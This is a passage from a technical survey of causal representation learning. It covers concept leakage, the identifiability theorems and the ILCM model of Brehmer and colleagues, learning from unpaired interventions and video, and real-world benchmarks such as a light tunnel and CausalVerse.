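The new system did best on most tasks, but its graphs were often poor. It made nine errors on Spring, and its AUPRC was low on both Spring and CausalWorld. Ding and colleagues don't report which variables they scored on these two tasks, so it is hard to tell what went wrong. The results on Balance and Gears are also less encouraging than the comparison with CausalVAE suggests. The true graphs have four and five arrows, respectively, in the versions of these scenes that Ding and colleagues describe. If the table uses the same graphs, a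 method that drew no arrows would make four and five errors, fewer than the new system and the same as ILCM.

More accurate readings didn't always lead to better predictions about interventions. In a scene with a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp, the calibration curve reduced the average error of the readings from 22.4 to 12.9 thousandths. Retraining the decoder and the part of the network that produces the readings reduced it further, to 11.4. But the retrained system's error in predicting the effects of interventions was 10.0, compared with 5.0 for the calibrated system. For larger interventions, the errors were 20.4 and 6.5. A straight-line correction did about as well as the curve, with an error of 4.8, or 6.7 for larger interventions.

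### Missing and redundant concepts

Most of these methods can go wrong if an important concept has no label. CausalVAE's face data include labels for age, baldness and beards. If the age label were missing, baldness and beards could still correlate because age affects both, and a method that assumes no latent confounders might draw a causal arrow between them. Ding and colleagues make this assumption, as does *FlexCausal* (2026), a successor to CausalVAE that gives each concept a block of several latent variables.

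FCI avoids the assumption, but if the data can't rule out latent confounders anywhere, it may identify every trait connected to the prediction as only a possible cause. Sani and colleagues suggest labelling conditions that affect the whole image, such as lighting or scanner settings, and using expert knowledge to exclude impossible arrows. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) builds the second option into a concept model, so that a person can forbid particular arrows or specify that a concept has no causes.

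Adding labels can create a different problem when some labels determine others. In the pendulum images, Yang and colleagues calculated the shadow's position and length from the other two labels by trigonometry, with no noise. As with the two-pixel camera, such exact relations can make independence tests remove true arrows.

The original bird annotations had a similar problem. They described the pattern on a bird's back with four yes-or-no labels: solid, spotted, striped and multi-coloured. If every back has exactly one pattern, any three of these labels determine the fourth. Sani and colleagues merged them into a single variable, and reduced 312 labels to 26 in the same way. They also grouped grey, black and brown as "dark", which makes interventions more ambiguous, since the network may respond differently to black and brown wings.

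### Information that leaks past the concepts

Concept leakage occurs when a model's concept variables carry information about the image beyond the concepts themselves. Suppose a bottleneck model has to identify a bird from the single concept "brown wings". It could learn to assign that concept a probability of 0.91 for sparrows and 0.94 for wrens. Both numbers mean "brown wings" to a person, but the next stage of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. It would then be false to explain that the model predicted "sparrow" because the wings are brown. If a person corrected the concept to exactly 1, the difference would be lost and the prediction could get worse.

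Leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the missing information would improve the model's predictions. Forcing each concept to be exactly 0 or 1 would block this leakage, but a model with too few concepts would then lose accuracy. Dominici and colleagues train their second predictions on true labels, partly to reduce leakage, since a true label contains no hidden signal.

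Their architecture still leaves room for some. To preserve accuracy, Causal CGMs represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number:

v′ⱼcⱼ⁺ + (1 − v′ⱼ)cⱼ⁻

Here v′ⱼ is the predicted value of the concept, and the model uses the vector cⱼ⁺ when the concept is present and cⱼ⁻ when it is absent. It calculates both vectors from the image, so they can contain other details of the image. Correcting the concept's value switches from one vector to the other but doesn't remove those details. Each variable also depends on its own latent vector uᵢ, which also comes from the image and has no human meaning. The graph therefore shows how concepts influence one another inside the model, but not everything that influences a prediction.

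### The cost of labels

The bird dataset has 11,788 images with 312 labels each, or nearly 3.7 million labels in total. Labelling medical images may require specialists. For the chest X-rays, Sani and colleagues avoided this work by using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, but such labels can cover only what the radiologists wrote down. The simulated scenes of Ding and colleagues come with exact labels, unlike real scenes.

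Other models can do some of the labelling. Dominici and colleagues used automatically extracted concepts for the CIFAR10 photographs, and the resulting graph contained sensible links, such as one between "beak" and "bird". *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) cites post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add concepts to a network after training, and VLG-CBM, which uses models trained on both images and text to guide the choice of concepts. Incorrect automatic labels can introduce errors into the graph.

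Sani and colleagues also looked for ways to extract features without labels, but found none that suited their purpose. Other researchers had used autoencoders and independent component analysis on medical images, but the features these methods extract don't necessarily correspond to anything a person would recognise. Sani and colleagues concluded that people may have to choose the concepts, especially when checking a model for a particular bias.

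## Learning variables and graph from interventions without labels

Interventions can sometimes replace labels. Brehmer and colleagues proved in 2022 that pairs of images from before and after random interventions can determine both the causal variables and their graph. They call this weak supervision because the learner doesn't choose the interventions and isn't told which variable each one changed. The pairs must still meet demanding conditions, which much of the related work tries to avoid.

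### Pairs of images with the same noise

Suppose a robot arm can press a lamp's button. The causal variables are the arm's position, z₁, and the lamp's brightness, z₂, and they follow a simple SCM:

- z₁ := ε₁
- z₂ := z₁ + ε₂

Each pair of images comes about in three stages:

1. Random noise values determine z₁ and z₂, and the mixing function turns these into the first image, x = g(z).
2. An intervention picks one variable at random, or none, and gives it a new random value that doesn't depend on its causes.
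3. The other variables keep their old noise values, anything that the target affects adjusts, and the mixing function produces the second image, x̃.

The learner sees only x and x̃. If ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 0.5, the scene starts at z = (1, 1.5), and different interventions have these results:

| Intervention | z₁ and z₂ afterwards | Noise that would normally produce this state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
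| Move the arm to 3 | 3 and 3.5 | 3 and 0.5 |
| Set the lamp to 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 |

Moving the arm changes both variables, while setting the lamp changes only the lamp. Someone who could observe z₁ and z₂ directly would conclude that the arm affects the lamp. But the learner has only pixels, and might describe the scene with other variables, such as z₁ and z₂ − z₁.

### The theorem and its assumptions

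A latent causal model consists of an SCM, a mixing function and a distribution over interventions. Brehmer and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions below, two such models produce the same distribution of image pairs if and only if they are the same except for the order of the variables and an invertible rescaling of each one. Their graphs are then identical apart from the names of the variables. For example, two models of a row of dominoes are equivalent in this sense if one numbers the dominoes from the front and records whether each is standing, while the other numbers them from the back and records whether each has fallen.

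It assumes:

- **Perfect interventions on single variables.** Each intervention changes at most one variable directly and cuts it off from its usual causes.
- **All targets represented.** Every variable is the target in some of the pairs.
- **Invertible mechanisms.** Given a variable's causes, its value determines its noise term.
- **An invertible mixing function.** Each image determines the values of all the causal variables.
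- **Real-valued variables.** Each variable and each noise term is a single real number.

The functions must also be smooth, the noise terms independent, and the graph faithful and free of cycles.

The proof starts from two models, with variables z and z′, that produce the same image pairs. Because both mixing functions are invertible, we can turn z into an image and recover z′ from that image. This gives a function φ from z to z′, and the proof shows in three steps that φ can only reorder and rescale the variables.

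1. **Matching the targets.** With two variables, a pair of states consists of four numbers, but once we know the target only three are free: the two starting values and the target's new value. Pairs with different targets therefore lie on different three-dimensional surfaces in a four-dimensional space, and these surfaces overlap with probability zero. Since φ must carry surfaces to surfaces, each target in one model corresponds to one target in the other.
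2. **Separating the variables.** After a perfect intervention, the target's new value is independent of the starting state. This must hold in both models, so when φ computes the target's new value in the second model, the result can't depend on the starting state either. For real-valued variables, this is possible only if φ computes each z′ variable from the matching z variable alone.
3. **Matching the graphs.** An intervention on one variable can change another only if the first is its direct or indirect cause. Both models must agree on this, and comparing their mechanisms then shows that they also agree on the direct causes.

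The second step rules out z₂ − z₁ as a causal variable in the lamp example. After someone sets the lamp to 4, the difference is 3 if the arm is at 1 and 2 if the arm is at 2. The difference still depends on the arm, so setting the lamp was not a perfect intervention on z₂ − z₁.

### What fails without each assumption

Brehmer and colleagues consider the assumption of perfect interventions the biggest mismatch with many real systems. Suppose an intervention on the lamp replaces only ε₂, so the lamp's brightness still depends on the arm. The difference z₂ − z₁ equals ε₂, so intervening on the lamp gives it a new value independent of the arm, and moving the arm leaves it unchanged. A model with the variables z₁ and z₂ − z₁ and no arrow between them therefore explains the same image pairs as the true model.

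If interventions never target some variables, the data may still determine part of the model. For instance, interventions on an effect can help identify its causes. Brehmer and colleagues left open exactly what remains identifiable in such cases.

The theorem also fails for variables that are angles. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are angles and interventions on z₂ choose every angle with equal probability. Then z₂ − z₁ is also uniformly random, whatever z₁ is, so it passes the test that excluded it before, and a model with no arrow fits again. A variable with several components, such as a position in space, causes a similar problem, because we can rotate its components by an amount that depends on another variable. Variables on the real line avoid this problem because only two smooth transformations preserve a given distribution, one increasing and one decreasing, and φ can't switch smoothly between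 them.

The theorem requires an invertible mixing function, so every causal variable must be visible in every image. It doesn't apply if the arm sometimes hides the lamp, or if an unseen power cut affects several lamps at once. Brehmer and colleagues knew of no causal representation learning method that could detect a variable with no direct influence on the data, and they describe latent confounders as an unsolved problem.

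Rewriting an SCM to have invertible mechanisms can change its predictions about pairs of images with the same noise. Such a pair shows what would have happened to the same scene under an intervention, which is a counterfactual. We can rewrite almost any SCM this way without changing its predictions for passive data or experiments, but models that match on every experiment can still differ on counterfactuals, as the coin-flip example at the start showed.

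### Why learning an explicit graph gets stuck

The theorem guarantees that a model which fits enough pairs perfectly has the right variables and graph, but it doesn't provide a way to find that model. Brehmer and colleagues first tried the direct approach, a variational autoencoder with the causal variables as its latent variables and an explicit graph. Learning either the variables or the graph is hard until the other is right.

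Training often stopped with the variables partly separated and a graph that had the right connections but some reversed arrows. Such a graph is often Markov equivalent to the true one, so it fits the first image of each pair equally well. Changing the variables gradually from there makes the fit worse before it gets better, so gradient descent doesn't make those changes.

Training a separate model for each possible graph and keeping the best worked more often. In tests with three variables, the median of three runs found the correct graph in four of six datasets. In nearly every dataset, though, one run succeeded and another failed because of the random starting point alone. The search also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Counting graphs that differ only in variable names as one, there are six graphs without cycles for three variables and more than a trillion for ten.

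### Implicit latent causal models

The alternative that Brehmer and colleagues propose is the implicit latent causal model (ILCM), which has no explicit graph during training. Its latent variables are the noise values in the last column of the lamp table, called noise encodings. The solution function s turns noise into causal variables, in this case s(e₁, e₂) = (e₁, e₁ + e₂), and the encodings of the two images are

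e = s⁻¹(z) and ẽ = s⁻¹(z̃)

The second encoding is the noise that would have produced the new state if nobody had intervened. Moving the arm changes both causal variables but only the first noise encoding, and in general an intervention changes only its target's encoding. This makes the target easy to infer:

1. An encoder estimates e and ẽ from the two images.
2. The model gives each variable a probability of being the target, which is higher the more its encoding differs between the images.
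3. For all the other variables, the model replaces the two encodings with a single shared value. If it has chosen the wrong target, its reconstruction of the images gets worse.
4. A decoder turns the encodings back into images.

The causal structure comes from the prior, which specifies how the encodings should be distributed. The components of e are independent standard Gaussians. Encodings of variables that weren't targets must stay the same. For the target i, the model computes the causal variable

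z̃ᵢ = sᵢ(ẽᵢ; other components of e)

and this must follow a standard Gaussian distribution that doesn't depend on e, as a perfect intervention requires. In the lamp example, setting the brightness to 4 gives ẽ₂ = 3 when the arm is at 1 and ẽ₂ = 2 when the arm is at 2. The model can remove this dependence only by adding e₁ back, and so it learns that z₂ = e₁ + e₂. The arrow from the arm to the lamp is now implicit in the fact that s₂ uses e₁.

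Brehmer and colleagues found it much easier to train the encoder with a simplified prior first and add the solution functions later. They then extract the graph in one of two ways. The first is to run ENCO, an existing causal discovery algorithm that uses interventions, on the learned variables and inferred intervention targets. The second is a heuristic that finds each variable's direct and indirect causes by hiding one noise encoding at a time and checking which causal variables change. It then rewrites each mechanism in terms of those causes and keeps an arrow only where the mechanism still depends on the cause directly.

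### Results on simulated images

The tests, published in 2022, all used simulated data. The Causal3DIdent images show an object under a coloured spotlight. The three causal variables are the object's hue, the spotlight's hue and the spotlight's position. Brehmer and colleagues made six versions, each with a different graph and 100,000 training pairs. Because hues are angles, the researchers used only part of the colour circle to avoid the problem described above.

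They also built CausalCircuit, in which a robot arm can press the buttons of a red, a green and a blue light. The arm's position affects all three lights, and the green and blue lights also make the red one brighter, so the graph has five arrows. An autoencoder first reduced each 512-by-512 image to 16 numbers.

The table compares ILCM with a similar model that also learns from pairs but assumes the variables don't affect one another. The disentanglement score is 1 if each learned variable carries information about only one true variable.

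| | Two-variable toy data | Causal3DIdent | CausalCircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement, ILCM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Disentanglement, no causal links | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Correct targets, ILCM | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Correct targets, no causal links | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| SHD, ILCM with ENCO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHD, no causal links | 1 | 1.67 | 5 |

Both models identified the intervention targets equally well, so identifying the targets was not enough to find the causal variables. A likely reason is that a model without causal links can identify targets well by learning something close to the noise encodings, since an intervention changes only the target's encoding. The heuristic for extracting the graph did almost as well as ENCO, getting one arrow wrong across eight datasets.

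ILCM can also show the difference between changing a variable in an image and intervening on it. Brehmer and colleagues changed only the arm variable and generated a new image, in which the arm moved and the lights stayed as they were. When they instead intervened on the arm variable and computed the effects, the lights also came on.

ILCM worked less well outside these conditions. It had difficulty separating the variables when the lights could only be on or off, as one would expect from the theorem. The model of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, handles binary variables but needs a sparse measurement graph. In a further test with linear mechanisms, ILCM was reliable for up to about ten variables and got worse beyond that. It also made more errors on the more complicated scenes in the later comparison by Ding and colleagues.

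### Separate datasets instead of pairs

In many experiments, no individual is measured both before and after the intervention. Sequencing a cell's RNA usually destroys the cell, so biologists compare a group of treated cells with a group of untreated ones. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal et al., 2022) therefore describes such unpaired data as more realistic for biology than paired data.

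Unpaired datasets can still reveal the causal variables, because some of the unknowns cancel when we compare them. Suppose that datasets a and b come from two different perfect interventions on the same variable zᵢ. All the other mechanisms are the same in both, and so is the mixing function, so the ratio of their probability densities at an image x depends only on zᵢ:

p_a(x) / p_b(x) = p_a(zᵢ) / p_b(zᵢ)

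If zᵢ is Gaussian with variance 1 in both datasets, and its mean is 1 in a and 0 in b, the logarithm of this ratio is zᵢ − ½. We can therefore recover zᵢ, up to its scale, without knowing anything about how the variables produce images.

This is the main idea behind a theorem in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023). The theorem covers any number of variables and allows nonlinear mechanisms and nonlinear mixing, but it needs two different perfect interventions on each variable. The researcher must know which two datasets share a target, though not what the target is. They might know this if both datasets came from the same experiment run with different settings. The density ratio must also always rise or always fall as zᵢ increases, since otherwise different values of zᵢ could give the same ratio.

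With only one intervention per variable, we have to compare the interventional data with passive data, in which zᵢ still depends on its causes. The ratio then involves those causes too, which makes the problem harder. For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that passive data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, apart from finely tuned coincidences between the mechanisms. They checked this on 50 simulated two-variable systems. Only models with the right graph and intervention targets had an MCC close to 1, and in most cases the right model also fitted new data best.

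In the linear case, Squires and colleagues need only one perfect intervention per variable for any number of variables. One of their examples has two latent variables and two observations:

- z₂ := ε₂ and z₁ := −z₂ + ε₁
- x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂ and x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂

An intervention reduces the variance of z₂ from 1 to ¼. To see its effect, we compare the precision matrix of the observations, which is the inverse of their covariance matrix, before and after:

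| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for x₁ | 3.25 | 6.25 | +3 |
| Entry for x₁ and x₂ | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Entry for x₂ | 5 | 8 | +3 |

For Gaussian data, these changes mean that the log density ratio depends on the observations only through (x₁ + x₂)². Since x₁ + x₂ = z₂, the comparison recovers the target of the intervention, but not z₁. The data fit equally well if we replace z₁ with z₁ + z₂, which is independent of z₂, so they don't show whether there is an arrow between the two variables. Determining this would take another dataset, with an intervention on z₁.

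Squires and colleagues prove that this holds generally. With d latent variables, passive data and d perfect interventions are enough, and in the worst case at least d single-variable interventions are necessary. The change in the precision matrix has rank one when the target has no causes and rank two otherwise, so an algorithm can find the variables without causes first and then work down the graph. If the interventions change a variable's dependence on its causes without removing it, the data determine only whether one variable causes another, not whether it does so directly. The 2025 paper *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* describes a similar gap between the two kinds of intervention.

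Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, extend the linear result to nonlinear mixing but still assume linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, focus on the graph. They need at most one unknown intervention per latent variable and don't assume faithfulness or a known number of variables.

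In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that log density ratios play the same role in the proofs of many such theorems. They also use the ratios to work out when two models that agree on the observed interventions must agree on new ones.

### Image sequences

Video can also substitute for exact pairs, because each frame shows the state from which the next one develops. CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) learns from image sequences with recorded intervention targets. It can handle variables with several components, such as an object's rotation in three dimensions, and recovers the part of each variable that the interventions affect.

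BISCUIT (Lippe et al., 2023) removed the need for recorded intervention targets. The method is given an agent's actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, but not which variables they affected. It assumes that each variable has two modes, one for when the agent is interacting with it and one for when it isn't, and learns the switch between them along with the variables. The variables must also respond to different patterns of actions so that the method can distinguish them.

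As Brehmer and colleagues point out, CITRIS assumes that causes take time to act, so that effects appear in later frames. A slow camera can violate this assumption. Resani and Shi (*Do-JEPA*, 2026) tested a related method on six simulated objects in a ring, where each object affected the next. With one step of this process between frames, the method identified almost perfectly which objects directly affected which others, with an F1 score of 0.999 (1 is best). With four steps between frames, the score fell to 0.337. If A affects B and B affects C before the next frame, the images look the same as if A had affected both directly. The method still identified fairly well which objects influenced which others indirectly, with a score of 0.894.

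### Fewer interventions

Requiring one intervention per variable can be demanding. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number for linear models by letting each intervention hold several unknown variables fixed at once. For any two variables, one dataset must include an intervention on the first but not the second, and another must include the reverse. Six interventional datasets are enough for 20 variables, because each variable can be a target in a different set of three datasets, and there are 20 such sets. In general, the number of datasets needed grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. The paper also gives guarantees for finite data, which earlier theorems usually lack.

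In return, they need data at two noise levels, with the variance of each variable's noise changing by a different factor. Two such passive datasets are enough to separate the noise terms in a linear model, so the interventions are needed only to determine how those terms combine into causal variables.

| Result | Data required | Main assumptions | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | Pairs with the same noise; perfect interventions on every variable, targets unknown | Real-valued variables; invertible mechanisms and mixing | Variables and graph |
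| CITRIS | Image sequences with known targets | Effects take at least one frame | The parts of the variables that interventions affect |
| BISCUIT | Image sequences with known actions, targets unknown | Two modes per variable; different response patterns | Variables |
| Squires and colleagues | Passive data and one perfect intervention per variable | Linear mechanisms and mixing | Variables and graph |
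| Buchholz and colleagues | Passive data and one perfect intervention per variable | Linear mechanisms, Gaussian noise | Variables and graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Passive data and one perfect intervention per variable | No finely tuned coincidences | Variables and graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Two perfect interventions per variable; shared targets known | Number of variables known; interventions differ everywhere | Variables and graph |
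| Jiang and Aragam | At most one unknown intervention per variable | Conditions on which variables affect which measurements | Graph |
| Lee and colleagues | About log d interventions on several unknown variables at once | Linear mechanisms and mixing; two noise levels | Variables, graph and targets |

None of these results determines the scale of the variables, and only CITRIS, which uses recorded intervention targets, determines which variable is which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that without the scale, a recovered model can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention, but can still determine how strongly each variable influences the others, using a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

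### How weak is the supervision?

The pairs in Brehmer and colleagues' theorem need no labels, but few real experiments could produce them, because everything random in the scene except the target must take the same value in both observations. For this reason, von Kügelgen and colleagues describe paired data as harder to obtain than separate datasets, even though separate datasets require more elaborate theorems.

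Simulators can produce exact pairs. Resani and Shi save the complete state of a simulated scene, including its random-number generator, and run it forward twice with different actions. Repeating a run gives an identical result. They point out that two real trials share neither the noise nor the exact starting state, so the difference between them is noisy and may be biased.

Their experiments also show that the pairing itself helps. They trained two models on the same simulated images, but only one learned from the differences within each pair. That model's errors in predicting the effects of actions, measured in its internal variables, were 28.4% smaller than the other's.

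*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) lists two other possible sources of matched runs: learned generative models and environments that someone can reset. A generative model can produce pairs by reusing its noise, but the pairs then depend on the model's assumptions about what the noise controls, which can't be checked with ordinary data. Resetting works for games, computer programs and trained neural networks, but pairs from a neural network reveal the causal structure of its computation, not of the scene in a photograph it processes.

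Brehmer and colleagues had in mind a learner watching video of someone else taking actions. Two frames close together share most of their noise, but the action's effects may not have finished spreading by the second. If the frames are further apart, other things change as well. They say it remains to be tested whether their theorem is a useful approximation for such data.

Methods that don't try to recover the whole causal model can use rougher pairs. In *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, Alimisis and Diou (2025) represent an action by the change it causes between two images. They encourage this representation to involve few variables and to be the same in every scene. On synthetic and real-world images, it performed much better than earlier methods under unfamiliar conditions.

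For the bird photographs, each exact pair would have to show the same bird in the same pose and light, with one trait altered at random. Nobody can photograph such a pair, and creating one with an image editor would require some of the knowledge that the pairs were supposed to provide.

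## Tests on systems whose true causes are known

Researchers usually test causal representation learning on data they generated to fit the assumptions of their own theorems. Such tests can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for real camera images. Checking this requires real images and a record of what caused them. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses both, collected from a machine whose settings the researchers controlled.

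A method can fail on such data because its assumptions don't hold, which Gamella and colleagues call misspecification. In that case, even unlimited images and perfect training might not help. A method can also fail when its assumptions hold but training doesn't find the right answer, perhaps because there are too few images, the network is unsuitable, or the code has a bug.

### The light tunnel

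The machine is a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarisers. Five settings determine each image: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles of the two polarisers, θ₁ and θ₂. Sensors also record the lamp's current, the polarisers' angles and the light at three points.

The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LED settings, except where the picture is overexposed. The polarisers multiply the light by a factor proportional to

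cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ allows for light that gets through even when the polarisers are at right angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polarisers' frames form a halo at the edge of the image that reveals each angle. Different settings therefore give different images, as most of the theorems require. To check this, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images. It predicted the settings for new images with an R² of 0.98 on one of their datasets and 0.91 on the other.

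The tunnel's images are simpler than those in most simulated benchmarks, which use video games or rendered three-dimensional scenes. They are so simple that a small neural network can produce convincing copies from the five settings. But the tunnel's real images contain noise, which simulated ones usually lack. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own errors, and the relative strength of these two sources depends on the polarisers.

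The causal graph among the settings is artificial. Turning up the red LED has no physical effect on the green one, so a computer program creates the arrows by choosing each setting partly based on others. The tunnel therefore tests assumptions about the mixing function but not about how real causes affect one another. Gamella and colleagues add that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, though success in the tunnel wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere.

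They also fed the same settings into a noiseless simulator. If a method works on the simulated images but not on the real ones, something about the real mixing is probably responsible. If it fails on both, noise can't fully explain the failure.

### Learning from interventions in the tunnel

The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues compares data collected without interventions with data from interventions on single variables. Gamella and colleagues tested it using a linear SCM with Gaussian noise and one intervention on each of the five settings, as the method's theorem requires. They used 10,000 images from each intervention and 10,000 collected without interventions.

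| | Real images | Noiseless simulation |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| SHD | 7.6 | 2.0 |

These are averages over five runs, and a reversed arrow counts as two errors. On the simulated images, every run reversed or misplaced one arrow. On the real images, the runs produced very different graphs. The researchers also gave the method the number of arrows to draw, which nobody would know in a real application.

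The simulated result, an MCC of 0.89, is good but may not be a complete success. The linear mixture of two independent variables in the earlier example had the same score, and correlations among the settings can raise the score further.

Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure on real images to misspecification, because the method assumes a mixing function without noise. The method's theory can be extended to additive noise, but the tunnel's noise is not additive. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since none of 54 combinations of training settings raised the average recovery score above 0.36.

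Two things make this diagnosis less certain. The simulator smooths out some fine reflections as well as the noise, so the two sets of images differ in more than noise. Gamella and colleagues also suggest that noise may make the interventions too hard to detect statistically. If so, the failure would be partly one of estimation, and more images might help.

### Several views of the same scene

Dingling Yao, Francesco Locatello and others published a multiview method in 2024 that learns from different measurements of the same scene. If two views depend on some of the same variables, the method should recover those variables as a block and discard the rest. Gamella and colleagues paired the camera images with three other views:

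- the lamp's current and the readings of the first two light sensors, which depend only on the three colours;
- the reading of the first polariser's angle sensor;
- the reading of the second polariser's angle sensor.

The method recovered the colours fairly well. In one set of tuning runs, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue. This was surprising, because different colours can produce similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the theorem. R² was only about 0.38 for each angle in the same runs, although the angles should have been easier to recover because each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly. Results on the simulated images were similar.

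The failure on the angles looks like an estimation problem. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image network with labels, it predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993, so the network could extract them, but multiview training didn't lead it to. The researchers suggest that colours are easier to learn because an image file stores red, green and blue separately, while the angles have subtler effects, but they describe this as a guess made after seeing the results.

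### Sequences from the tunnel

CITRIS, which learns from image sequences with recorded intervention targets, did worst. Its training data came from a 100,000-step process in which the brightness of green moved towards that of red, and the brightness of blue towards that of green, with random disturbances. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise.

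CITRIS assigns a group of learned variables to each true one. On the real images, each group predicted its own variable with an average R² of only 0.09, although one group predicted a different variable with an R² of 0.62. The scores on simulated images were almost the same, at 0.12 and 0.64. Gamella and colleagues calculated these scores on extra images with independently chosen settings, so correlations among the settings can't explain the high score for the wrong variable. CITRIS had learned something about the scene but had not separated the true variables or matched its groups to them correctly.

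Noise is not the main reason CITRIS failed, because its theory allows for noisy observations and it also failed without noise. Training for twice as long didn't help, and neither did giving CITRIS the correct number of variables or fixing the assignment of learned variables to true ones. Gamella and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suspect that a problem in one of the method's many parts, such as the image encoder, may have spread to the others.

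### Reproducing the methods

Before these tests, Gamella and colleagues checked their code by running the methods on synthetic data like those in the original papers, so a simple bug probably doesn't explain the failures. For the multiview method and CITRIS, however, the researchers can't rule out unsuitable networks or insufficient data.

Getting the methods to run was difficult. Many had no public, documented and tested code, so the researchers chose only from methods that had such code or whose developers supplied it. They also needed help from the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods. Small decisions could matter a great deal. The contrastive method failed if the noise terms in the SCM didn't average to zero, and some results changed drastically with the network's design or how the data was prepared.

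Because the researchers had a record of the true settings, they could tell when a choice had made the results worse, which someone with only unlabelled photographs could not do. The original CITRIS experiments also used the true variables to choose among trained models, a step that Gamella and colleagues left out as unrealistic. They conclude that theory is no longer the field's only bottleneck and that researchers should put as much effort into making existing methods work reliably as into theory.

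### CausalVerse

The 24 scenes in *CausalVerse*, released in October 2025, look far more complicated than the tunnel's images but have no camera noise. They show people in rooms, physical processes, robots handling objects, and traffic. The dataset has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos, with 3 to 129 causal variables per scene. Because the scenes are simulated, researchers can change the causal graph or the number of camera views to deliberately satisfy or break a method's assumptions.

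One test used images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light passing through a transparent material. The researchers did not try to satisfy the methods' assumptions.

| Method | Mismatch with the test | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labels | None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | Too few views | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | Designed to recover only blocks | 0.43 | 0.97 |
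| Multiview | Designed to recover only blocks | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | Causal graph not necessarily sparse | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods without labels combined a high R² with a low MCC. Four independent variables with equal variance show how this can happen. Suppose a network learns

- ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) / 2
- ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄) / 2
- ẑ₃ = (z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄) / 2
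- ẑ₄ = (z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄) / 2

Adding the four learned variables and dividing by 2 gives z₁ exactly, and similar formulas give the others, so R² is 1. But each learned variable has a correlation of only 0.5 or −0.5 with each true one, so the MCC is 0.5. The network has kept all the information about the scene without separating the variables.

Like mixing, a nonlinear change of scale lowers the MCC. For example, a Gaussian variable has a correlation of 0.77 with its own cube. Spreading one variable over several learned ones, like the angle stored as a sine and cosine, also lowers it. Joshi and colleagues got an MCC of about 0.65 with ten learned variables for each true one. Most of the averages in the table are well below these values, so mixing is still the most likely explanation.

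The theory behind the contrastive and multiview methods guarantees recovery only of blocks of variables, so a low MCC doesn't contradict it. Sufficient Change is meant to recover individual variables from differences in their distributions between views. If n variables change with the view, it needs at least 2n + 1 views, so four views are enough for only one such variable. *CausalVerse* generated 40,040 new images of the spring with enough views, and the method's MCC clearly improved. This is good evidence that a false assumption caused at least part of the original failure.

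False information about the views can be worse than too little. When Sufficient Change was given wrong labels for the room shown in each image of people, its R² fell to −6.8, meaning its predictions were much worse than always guessing the average.

Videos were harder still. On scenes of falling objects and a robot, five methods designed for sequences had MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25 and R² between 0.49 and 0.65. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty with the falling objects to their small size, which makes changes over time hard to see. That would be an estimation problem, but the test doesn't rule out that the methods' assumptions were also false.

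### Changing only the training objective

In May 2026, Li and colleagues used *CausalVerse* to test the effect of ordinary training objectives. They kept each method's causal constraint, the part meant to make its variables causal, and changed only the task the network had to perform. For images, they used Sufficient Change on the ball and slope, which has seven variables. For video, they used TDRL on the robot scene, which has 57 variables. TDRL's constraint makes each state of the scene follow from earlier ones.

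| Training task | MCC, images | MCC, video |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input (the usual task) | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Contrastive: match related views or frames | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted one | 0.57 | Not run |
| Predict one view from another | 0.44 | Not run |
| Predict the next frame | Not run | 0.24 |
| Sort examples into clusters | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Fill in hidden parts | 0.38 | 0.08 |
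| Reconstruct the network's intermediate features | Not run | 0.08 |

Contrastive training was best in both settings. R² varied much less for images, from 0.88 to 0.94, so the choice of task mainly affected how well the variables were separated. A further test used a different constraint, which limits how many image features each variable affects. In that test, reconstructing clean images from corrupted ones raised the MCC from 0.40 to 0.47.

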